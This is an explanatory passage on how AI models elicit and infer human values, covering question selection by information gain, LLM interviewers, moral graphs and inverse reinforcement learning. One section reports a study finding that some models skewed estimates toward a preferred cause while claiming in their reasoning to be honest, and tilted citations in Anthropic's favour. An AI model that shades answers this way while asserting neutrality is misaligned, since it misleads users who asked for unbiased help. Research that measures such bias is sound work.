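| Option X (privacy, cost) | Option Y (privacy, cost) | Chance of X under the privacy hypothesis | Chance of X under the cost hypothesis | Expected gain in bits |
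|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 | 4, 8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 6.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 6.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The assistant learns nothing from a question when both hypotheses give each answer the same probability. If one site is both cheaper and more private, Leila will almost certainly choose it, and the assistant will still give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Those probabilities wouldn't change even if she picked the worse site, because that choice was equally unlikely under both hypotheses.

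Bıyık and colleagues point out that expected information gain also equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when answering. The agent should therefore ask questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers it can't predict. An earlier method, volume removal, ignored how hard a question was for the person. A robot using it to learn how fast to reach for a plate might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because the answer would cut the range of possible speeds in half. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal.

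Fifteen people also tried both methods on simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method and found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the result agrees with the mathematics.

A paired question can yield at most 1 bit of information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) says that gains tend to shrink as learning continues. In the hotel example, a second question with the same scores would yield only about 0.20 bits, because the assistant already leans towards one hypothesis.

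### Choosing questions one at a time

Active learning means choosing each question in light of the answers so far. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a prior over possible weights. Practical systems use many more than two hypotheses.
2. It lists candidate questions and calculates the expected information gain of each.
3. It asks the question with the highest gain.
4. It updates its posterior with the answer, using Bayes' rule.
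5. It stops if it has met its stopping condition, and otherwise returns to step 2.

It is often better for the agent to ask a question that informs many preferences, although asking about whatever it is least sure of would be easier. Leila's answer about giving out a phone number could help the assistant with hotels, shops and doorbell cameras, while her answer about high floors would help only with floors, even if the assistant has no idea whether she likes them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) draws this distinction and scores a question by how much it should reveal about the structure that connects all of a person's preferences.

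People also sometimes ignore questions, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) multiplies a question's expected gain by the probability of getting an answer. If there is a 30% chance that Leila would answer the 0.87-bit question, it is worth 0.26 bits. The 0.35-bit question, with a 90% chance of an answer, is worth 0.31 bits and should come first.

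The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. An agent can also stop when its estimate settles. In some simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), the learner stopped once its estimate had moved by less than 0.01 for five rounds in a row. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove this rule is optimal by their measure, because earlier answers can only reduce the expected gain from later questions.

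If a question must yield more than 0.25 bits to justify interrupting Leila, the assistant should ask the hotel question once and not repeat it. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of her time is worth. The number of bits also doesn't show whether an answer would change what the assistant books, so that takes a separate calculation.

### When active learning helps with moral questions

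Researchers have also used active learning to study moral preferences, meaning people's views about what is right when an action could seriously harm others. A typical question describes two patients and asks which should get the only available kidney. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that active learning relies on three assumptions that may fail for such questions: the person's preferences stay stable during questioning, the agent's model can represent how she decides, and her answers are not too noisy.

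Keswani and colleagues tested each assumption on simulated people, each of whom answered up to 50 comparisons. In most runs, the simulated people weighed between 3 and 15 features. They compared two active methods with random questions, judging each by how well it predicted 1,000 new choices. One of the active methods was Bayesian and chose questions by information gain, as above.

Changes of mind hurt performance the most. In one test, the simulated people stopped weighing all the features and used only their most important one. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Unlike random questions, an active learner's questions depend on earlier answers, so outdated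 answers keep leading it to ask the wrong ones.

Active learning lost most of its advantage over random questions when the agent had the wrong model of how people decide. Some simulated people used if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 regardless of their exact age, while the agent assumed they used a weighted sum of features. In these cases, active learning was slightly better than random questions when there were many features, and similar or worse when there were few.

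The Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions when the simulated person had settled weights and the noise came from occasional mistakes in her answers, but it had almost no advantage when her weights varied from one question to the next.

An agent could give less weight to early answers, or consider several kinds of model at once, but Keswani and colleagues note that most such fixes require designers to know in advance which problem they will face. All the results come from simulations, so they show what would happen if people were unstable or noisy in these ways. Measuring how unstable people really are requires studies that repeat the same questions. A cautious assistant could mix some random questions in with the chosen ones, which would also help it notice when its predictions had stopped working.

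### VISTA: a profile from a few survey answers

An agent can ask fewer questions if it has already learned which answers tend to go together. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea. A neural network trained on other people's surveys converts a person's answers into a profile of 32 numbers and a measure of uncertainty. The numbers don't have names such as "privacy". A second network converts the profile into a steering vector, which adjusts a language model's internal activity without changing its weights. The adjusted model then predicts which answers the person would choose.

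VISTA also selects its own questions. It looks for the question that should reveal the most about the answers it must predict, which may not be the question that reveals the most about the profile. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

Xu and colleagues tested it on three datasets. The main one came from the World Values Survey and covered 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, who each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The second, PrimeX, contains 858 Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk, and their general beliefs about the world. The third, Food2D, consists of simulated people who differ in their taste for spicy and vegetarian food.

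On the World Values Survey, VISTA asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions before stopping. By then it had gained about 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would have given it. It reached 70% after two questions. A standard adaptive test reached at most 42% under any of its stopping thresholds, probably because it places each person on a single scale and these values are too varied for one.

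Those percentages are shares of a modest possible improvement. The profile model predicted 78.9% of a person's remaining answers when it had all her other answers, compared with 72.7% when it knew only the average respondent. VISTA beat the best version of the standard test by 1.65 percentage points. On PrimeX, it achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement with roughly a quarter of the questions, which was not clearly better than the standard test. On Food2D, the standard test stopped sooner and achieved a similar share of its own possible improvement.

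Personalisation also made some predictions worse. On PrimeX questions where a person held the majority view, steering reduced accuracy by 3.7 points, although it raised accuracy overall.

Given the same World Values Survey answers, VISTA was 2.6 points more accurate than the same language model with the answers in its prompt. On PrimeX the two were about equally accurate. The language model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and current models may make better use of a long prompt.

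Eight questions were enough because nearly 4,000 other people had already answered the same survey. Leila's assistant has no such collection of answers about hotel sites and running shoes. A company serving many households could build one, but only by pooling their answers, and Leila would probably object to that.

### What paired choices miss

The hotel example assumes that Leila cares only about privacy and cost. If she picked site X because it offers free cancellation, the assistant would still attribute the choice to privacy, and two such choices would make it 96% sure of the privacy hypothesis. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, accuracy fell as more of the relevant features were missing from the agent's list, and active learning lost its advantage. An assistant should suspect a missing value when its confident predictions keep failing. It can then ask an open-ended question. In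 *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to move from general questions to specific ones.

Some preferences concern a pattern of decisions and don't show up in any single choice. Suppose Leila wants Tomas and Nora to take turns choosing the Friday takeaway, with Nora getting slightly more than half the turns. Asked about a single Friday, she leans towards Nora. An assistant that asks her every week will conclude that Nora should always choose. Flanigan and Si construct a formal version of this error. They also prove that if a person cares about strict equality across cases, no number of separate choices between two options can reveal how much that equality matters to her. The assistant would have to ask her about the pattern directly.

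People may also be unable to choose. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people talked through kidney decisions and found signs of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or admitting that the choice was hard. They then simulated undecided people who were forced to pick and did so by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favouring patients like themselves. Decisions based on the weights learned from these choices were only slightly worse on average, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39% of the utility at stake.

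Allowing an "undecided" answer avoids this and can speed up learning, because indecision suggests that the options are closely matched. Suppose the assistant adds a third hypothesis, that Leila's weights are equal, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. If she calls the two hotel sites about equal, the new hypothesis's probability rises to about 0.45 under a version of the logistic rule that Bıyık and colleagues use. In Flanigan and Si's simulations with moderate indecision, a learner that used "undecided" answers had an error of 0.014 (out of a maximum of 2) in its weights after 100 questions. A learner that discarded those answers had an error of 0.34, because the questions people can't answer are not a random sample. The simulated people reported indecision exactly according to the learner's model, so the gains with real people would probably be smaller.

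A flat refusal is different from indecision. If the assistant asks what discount would make Leila share Nora's location with a shop and she declines to name one, she has probably set a limit. The assistant should record that limit as a rule instead of treating the question as unanswered.

Finally, people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of VISTA, which they tested only on survey answers and on opinions about survey topics. They cite psychological research which found that values predict behaviour only modestly, and that attitudes predict behaviour best when the attitude and the behaviour concern the same specific thing. Leila's answer to a question about two hotel sites should therefore predict her next booking better than her answer to a question about privacy in general.

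The assistant can go further and have Leila choose between real bookings, so that she gets the room she picks and pays for it. It can then ask only about offers that exist. Competing sites often charge similar prices and ask for similar data, and comparisons between such similar offers are the least informative.

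## Interviewing people in ordinary language

In a conversation, an assistant can ask about options that no shop offers, and the person can bring up things it hadn't thought to ask about. Suppose Leila's family wants a doorbell camera. The assistant starts with an open question, asking what would make her send one back. Leila says she doesn't want video of her front door on a company's servers. The assistant then tests the limits of that answer with an unusual example, called an edge case. It asks whether she would accept a camera that stores everything at home but lets Tomas watch live on his phone. She hesitates, and the assistant asks why. She says that Nora is sixteen and shouldn't have her parents checking what time she gets in.

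The assistant sums up that video must stay in the house and that nobody may use the camera to monitor other family members. Leila corrects the second rule. She doesn't mind Tomas seeing when she herself comes home, and only wants to protect Nora. Asking Leila to choose between two cameras that differed in price and data sharing would probably not have revealed her concern about Nora's evenings.

### Five minutes with GPT-4

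*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is right to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each person then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from the interview.

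Depending on the group, the interviewer asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up edge cases. Its instructions told it to ask whatever would reveal the most that earlier questions had not, to cover new ground each time and to keep questions short. It did not calculate information gain. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. For articles, two further groups labelled ready-made examples, which software picked either at random or for variety. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 in each group.

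Li and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers. By the end of the session, interviews had beaten written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, though for the moral questions the sample was too small to be sure. Open questions clearly beat labelling for articles. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less so.

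On email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than those made with no information. That may be chance, but some people stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about an edge case would have exposed the mismatch before the assistant relied on the rule.

### What later interviewers added

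In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to interview people and propose possible reasons for their judgments. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent picking apples near other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. The model then listed features the participant seemed to be relying on and suggested others, and the participant replied to both. Next, the participant saw the example the system could classify with the least certainty and explained their view of it. The model used the whole conversation to classify new cases.

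The version that discussed reasons got 68% of answers right, after adjusting for one answer being more common, compared with 59% for the version that didn't. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the scores were 65% and 53%. The gain in the second study is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 27 points.

Participants spent an average of 16 minutes on the interview in the first study and 18 in the second, and about 14 and 12 minutes labelling 50 cases. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached only 59% on respect but 79% on the car dilemmas, well above the interview. An interview is therefore not always the best use of someone's time. It seems to help most when people mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, for example, and only two people used the same set.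 Labels may be enough when a few features that the program can already measure explain most decisions.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a model to ask film viewers about general preferences before specific ones, such as genres before directors. They started with a viewer's complete profile, removed one detail at a time, beginning with the most specific, and trained the model to ask for the missing details in reverse order. They tested it on simulated viewers, who answer from a fixed profile and never change their minds.

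*Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or an AI system. The chats took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. Only students in the AI group skipped questions, and more text doesn't necessarily mean better information. The model was small enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware, so an assistant that interviewed Leila this way wouldn't have to send her answers to anyone.

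AI interviewers also have habits that a good human interviewer would avoid. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that language models tend to probe too little for personal examples and motivations. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes interviewers that press too hard, repeating nearly the same question when an answer is too thin. It also found that people who disliked a question often said so only in a survey after the interview, so a developer who reads only the transcripts would miss those complaints.

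### From a chat to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents an interview that moves people from slogans to values, treated as criteria for making choices. The interview is part of a process called Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot built on GPT-4 shows the participant a difficult message from an imaginary user and asks what an AI model should consider when replying.

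The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when she makes similar choices. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If she gets stuck, it asks for a story from her own life or about someone she admires.

It then checks whether each criterion matters to her in itself or is only a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the second is a value. Another prompt turns the remaining criteria into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.

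The list makes a card more specific than a word like "honesty". One person who values honesty may focus on doubts about her evidence, while another focuses on how her listener might misread her. Leila's card from the camera interview might be called "Room to grow up" and list chances for Nora to come and go without explaining herself. An assistant could apply that card to a phone tracker or the family calendar, where "privacy" alone would be too vague. As with other plain-text notes, the assistant would still need to ask Leila about prices.

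### Judging which value is wiser

Participants next judge whether one card's value is wiser than another's. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else.

It is hard to judge in the abstract whether one value is wiser than another, so GPT-4 writes short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure". When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context. The arrows and cards together form the moral graph.

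The values are ranked with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. It passes support along the arrows from each value to the ones judged wiser. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, both judgments count in favour of D.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. They used three deliberately divisive prompts, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The final graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

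Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair. The fairness question was somewhat narrow. Participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and said whether theirs was in a fair position.

There was also some sign that the graph can bring out the values of people with relevant experience. The card "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, its PageRank position rose, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one subject.

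These approval figures don't show that an AI system would behave better if it followed the graph, because Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on it. Participants approved a record of values without seeing the advice that would follow from it, which they might have disliked. Some values that people use themselves may also not suit an AI system in the same situation, as the paper notes about therapy.

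Another problem is that the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard a case for only one direction. They concede that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody knows how much. One could test for this by writing an equally good story for the reverse change and showing each version to half the participants. If most people in each half approved the change they saw, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

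### Summaries that people can edit

An assistant that learns from choices can also put its conclusions into sentences. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method scores every option on ten dimensions. After a person chooses between two options, it picks the three dimensions on which the options differed most and generates a statement about what the choice implies for each. Each statement uses one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" through "indifferent" to "love". If Leila picks a slow thriller over a comedy, the assistant might tell her that she loves suspense.

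Letting people keep or delete such statements improved predictions only for moral dilemmas. When another group could change a statement's level, for example from "love" to "like", accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The program averages a person's corrections on each dimension and moves the weights it learned from that person's choices towards that average.

Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. For dilemmas, the best predictions usually came from giving the corrections less influence than they had during the live sessions. A word like "love" is strong evidence about the weight a person gives something, but it doesn't measure that weight precisely.

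People can prefer an edited summary even when the edits haven't improved predictions, as the film participants did. Yun, Su and Wang found something similar with value profiles in *AI and My Values* (2026). Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and the system then predicted how they would answer a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Its predictions matched their real answers only moderately, and it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Some objected when the system made too much of things they had mentioned in passing.

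### How an interviewer shapes the answers

If the assistant asks "Since you care about privacy, shall I rule out cameras with cloud storage?", Leila may agree simply because the question assumes she cares about privacy. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested misleading questions in simulated witness interviews. People watched a video, then answered the same questions from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that used a language model. The language-model chatbot amplified false memories. The experiment tested memory, not values, but influence on values could be harder to notice because there is no video to check Leila's answer against.

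An interviewer can also supply the content of an answer. In Blair and colleagues' first study, several people revised their definition of respect after reading features that the model suggested. Blair and colleagues regard this as useful reflection, and it may well be. But the study can't show whether the predictions improved because people clarified their own views or because they adopted the model's.

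Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing, for each test question, the share of interviewed people who answered yes with the share among people who had only written a paragraph. They saw no shift, which is evidence against large effects. But for articles and moral questions they compared about 90 people with 30, so a shift of ten percentage points on a single question could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparing groups would also miss influence that pushed different people in opposite directions.

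A model may also have leanings of its own. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' values bias their answers when the user wants unbiased ones. They changed a detail that shouldn't matter and checked whether the answer changed. In one task, a model estimates a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. Another version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should favor the good cause about half the time.

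Betley and colleagues define bias as twice the amount by which the share of estimates favouring the good cause exceeds one half. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores, about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58%. The comparison between companies isn't quite fair, because the researchers developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models, and a model with weaker preferences has less bias to show. Claude often asserted in its reasoning that its estimate was honest while it kept adjusting the number until it favoured the good cause, so asking an AI interviewer whether it is neutral is a weak test.

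In another task, models were asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 more often chose activities it had rated highly when asked separately, with a correlation of 0.82 across 100 activities. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model had a tool that gave the exact time, which it could have used to choose at random, but fell to 0.14 when it had a coin-flip tool. The model may partly have been choosing what it thought best for the friends, since its ratings closely matched its views of what would be good for them.

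None of this evidence comes from interviews. Betley and colleagues tested models' answers and their work as agents, such as grading, but did not measure whether a model's values change the questions it asks or the replies people give. In the task most like summarizing an interview, a user asked for research papers relevant to a job offer. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making one's job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the duller job on offer was at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A model that condenses a half-hour interview into five sentences also chooses what to include, so the same bias could plausibly appear there.

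### Safeguards and how to test them

The easiest precaution is for the assistant to ask open questions before suggesting anything, and to present edge cases from both sides. If it asks whether Leila would pay €40 more to keep video at home, it should also ask whether she would accept cloud storage to save €40. Developers can teach this with instructions and sample questions, which *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) compares to training a human interviewer.

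Telling an AI agent to be fair doesn't always keep irrelevant information from biasing it. When Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers labeled with the names of different models, the names affected the grades. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment fixed this for Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex. Telling them exactly which columns to load fixed it for both. Similarly, if a shop pays the assistant's maker a commission on one camera, the interviewer should never see that fact. A separate program can also put the edge cases in random order, so that the model's preferences don't determine which ones Leila considers first.

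The assistant should support each sentence in its summary with a quote from Leila and mark anything it has inferred. She can then see that it based "video must stay in the house" on one remark. But quotes can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing, and Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on an AI system's explanations. It might help to ask Leila which sentence is least accurate instead of whether the summary is right, though that too needs testing.

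Developers can test the summariser without new interviews. They can give it two versions of a transcript that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as which company makes the camera, and compare the summaries over many runs. This adapts the design that Betley and colleagues used. To test the questions as well, developers would have to randomly assign real people to interviewers that suggest different things, then compare what those people choose afterwards. They would need about 400 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% on one question.

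Planted errors can show how carefully people check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of texts, and the researchers sometimes presented the text a person had rejected as the one she had chosen. They explained the deception afterwards. In a study, a developer could likewise add one false sentence to each summary and count how many people correct it. Suppose one sentence in ten is wrong to begin with. If people catch 60% of the errors and leave correct sentences alone, about 4% of the sentences they approve will still be wrong. If they catch only 20%, about 8% will be wrong, so their approval adds little.

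Finally, the developer can hold back some of a person's real choices and check whether her corrected summary predicts those choices better than the uncorrected one. For example, the developer could give the assistant each version of Leila's summary and see which one leads it to pick the camera she eventually bought.

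## Inferring values from choices and stated reasons

Leila's assistant can learn from her behaviour without interrupting her. It sees which tickets she buys, which sites she abandons when they ask for her date of birth, and which parcels she sends back. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) starts from choices people make in a real setting, partly because critics say value questionnaires ignore context. But someone who installs solar panels, for example, may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

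### From actions to a reward function

The standard method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to maximise its total score. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It considers the total over a whole sequence of actions because people often give something up now for a benefit later. For example, when Leila joins an airline's loyalty scheme, she gives away data today to get cheaper fares for years, but joining would look like indifference to privacy if it were considered alone.

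A typical IRL program works like this:

1. The designer lists the situations the person can be in, the actions available in each, and where each action leads.
2. The program describes each step by measurable features, such as the price, and guesses a weight for each feature.
3. It works out how a person with those weights would behave.
4. It compares this prediction with what the person actually did.
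5. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and returns to step 3.

Step 3 requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Under the most common one, which comes from maximum-entropy IRL (a method published in 2008), the probability of a sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward. This extends the logistic rule from the hotel example to whole sequences.

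Suppose Leila books ten flights. Each time, she can use a comparison site, where she pays €80 and five companies get her data, or book with the airline as a guest, where she pays €100 and only one company gets it. She books as a guest seven times. The assistant counts €10 as one unit of reward and estimates w, the number of units she would give up to keep her data from one company. The total reward is −10 − w for booking as a guest and −8 − 5w for using the comparison site.

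If w were 0, the model would predict that Leila books as a guest 12% of the time and shares her data with an average of 4.5 companies per flight. Her actual average is 2.2, so the assistant raises w. The predicted average matches hers when w is about 0.71, or a little over €7 per company.

As with the hotel sites, the estimate depends on how consistently the assistant assumes she chooses. If it counts €5 as one unit, which assumes she chooses more consistently, the estimate falls to about €6. If it counts €20 as one unit, the estimate rises to about €9. All three versions fit the ten bookings equally well. Bookings at other prices would help the assistant decide between them.

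### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. Other ambiguity disappears with more varied observations. If Leila always flies, the assistant can't tell whether she prefers trains to coaches until something like a strike grounds the planes and she has to choose between them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, however, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identify a kind of ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

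We can describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's skills, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose that p always chooses the actions that maximise reward. The opposite planner, −p, always chooses the actions that minimise it. Given the reward function −R, the planner −p minimises −R, which is the same as maximising R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce identical behaviour in every situation.

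One explanation of Leila's choices is that she values privacy and protects it competently. Another is that she wants as many companies as possible to have her address, but is so bad at getting what she wants that she always keeps it private. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would post her address online to help her.

These are only two of the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Leila might even want nothing at all and follow a fixed script. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. An assistant that tries to serve her could do very badly. Whatever it does, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's loss, compared with the best it could have done, at least half the largest loss possible.

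Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The fixed script is hardly longer than such a description, while a sensible account of Leila's values and particular biases would be more complex. The account in which she hates privacy only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as complex. These comparisons depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account was shortest. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

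Inference is still possible despite this result. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions that can't come from behaviour alone. A designer has to supply such assumptions. It is easy to rule out the interpretation that Leila hates privacy, but less extreme cases are harder. For example, if Leila has bought travel insurance with each of her last ten flights on a site that ticks the box by default, she may be cautious or may never have noticed the box.

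### Assumptions that help, and what they cost

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. Ten insurance purchases in a row would then be strong evidence that Leila wants insurance, since random mistakes seldom repeat. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort the inference.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and lists two ways researchers have tried to improve them. One is to add detail, such as a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. This works if the researchers know which biases to include, but each added bias is another possible explanation for the same choice. The other is to learn from data how people plan, which usually requires either knowing the person's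 goals in some cases or assuming that she is nearly rational.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the most common models of how people make decisions. It works out how much these models leave undecided about a person's reward function, and exactly how the person's behaviour may differ from each model before the conclusions about that function become faulty. To use those conditions, a designer still needs other evidence about how the person decides.

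Leila can supply some of it herself. If she says "I never noticed that box", she settles a question that a hundred more bookings on the same site would leave open. Believing her is also an assumption, because people can be wrong about their own reasons, but most people would accept it.

### Telling values from norms in the Ultimatum Game

Behaviour may also reflect what other people expect. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an observer could separate the influence of these expectations from that of a person's values in the Ultimatum Game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything.

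All the players were simulated. Each proposer combined two demands, using a weight that determined how much each counted. The first was the demand that suited its values, which depended on how much more it cared about wealth than fairness. The second was the demand that seemed normal, which it set halfway between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted.

An observer can separate a proposer's values from norms only if the norm changes while the values stay the same. Suppose a proposer demands 650 when the normal demand is 700. Its values alone might lead it to demand 600, with values and norm weighted equally, or 550, with values given only a third of the weight. The observer can't tell which is true from this demand alone. If rejections then push the normal demand down to 640, the proposer will ask for 620 in the first case and 610 in the second.

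The observer knew the formula and tried all 19,392 combinations of the two unknown settings. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. These combinations predicted the demands in those rounds very closely, so an assistant's good predictions don't prove it has understood someone's reasons. After ten rounds, the observer had narrowed the combinations to one in 57.4% of cases.

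Siebert and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing this down. In the first, the observer played extra rounds as the responder and chose its replies to shift the norm. This raised the share of single answers to 86.7% but took an average of 8.2 more rounds. In the second, the observer asked what the proposer would have demanded next if an earlier reply had been the opposite. This raised the share to 83.5% with only 1.8 questions.

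The results would probably be worse with real people, because the simulated proposers followed the observer's formula exactly and answered hypothetical questions perfectly. They also demanded more than the people in six experiments did, averaging 647 by the tenth round compared with 584. But the need for variation should still apply to real people. If Leila also stays silent after eight in a volunteer group whose members write at all hours, her office's norm is probably not the only reason for her silence.

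### Combining choices with written reasons

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) build on this idea to propose that when a person's choices and stated reasons conflict, an AI agent should prioritize the reasons. They give the example of Alice, who values privacy but shares a photo from her conference talk because recognition matters more to her that day. An agent that saw only that choice would be misled about how much she values privacy. But if she never considered privacy when making decisions, she probably wouldn't value it.

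Their method starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options. Suppose Leila divides 100 points between two ways of buying food. She gives 60 to a supermarket with a loyalty card and 40 to the weekly market. The assistant's table links the supermarket to cost and quality, and the market to privacy and quality. Leila explains that the card saves €15 a week and that nobody at the market records what the family eats. The assistant could rank her values in three ways:

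| Evidence used | What the assistant does | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Gives each value the points of every option linked to it | Quality (100), cost (60), privacy (40) |
| Reasons | Counts how many reasons mention each value | Cost and privacy tied, then quality |
| Choices corrected by reasons | Starts from the first order, and removes a value's link to an option if her reason for that option mentions a lower-ranked value instead | Cost (60), privacy (40), quality (0) |

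The agent can apply two further rules. If the choices leave two values tied and Leila mentions only one of them in her reasons, the agent ranks that one higher. The other rule covers reasons that seem to contradict each other. If the table had linked both cost and privacy to both places, her reason for the supermarket would suggest that cost matters more, while her reason for the market would suggest the opposite. The agent would then conclude that she doesn't use the supermarket for privacy or the market for cost, and remove those two links. The full method applies the rule for contradictory reasons first, then the correction in the table, then the tie-breaker.

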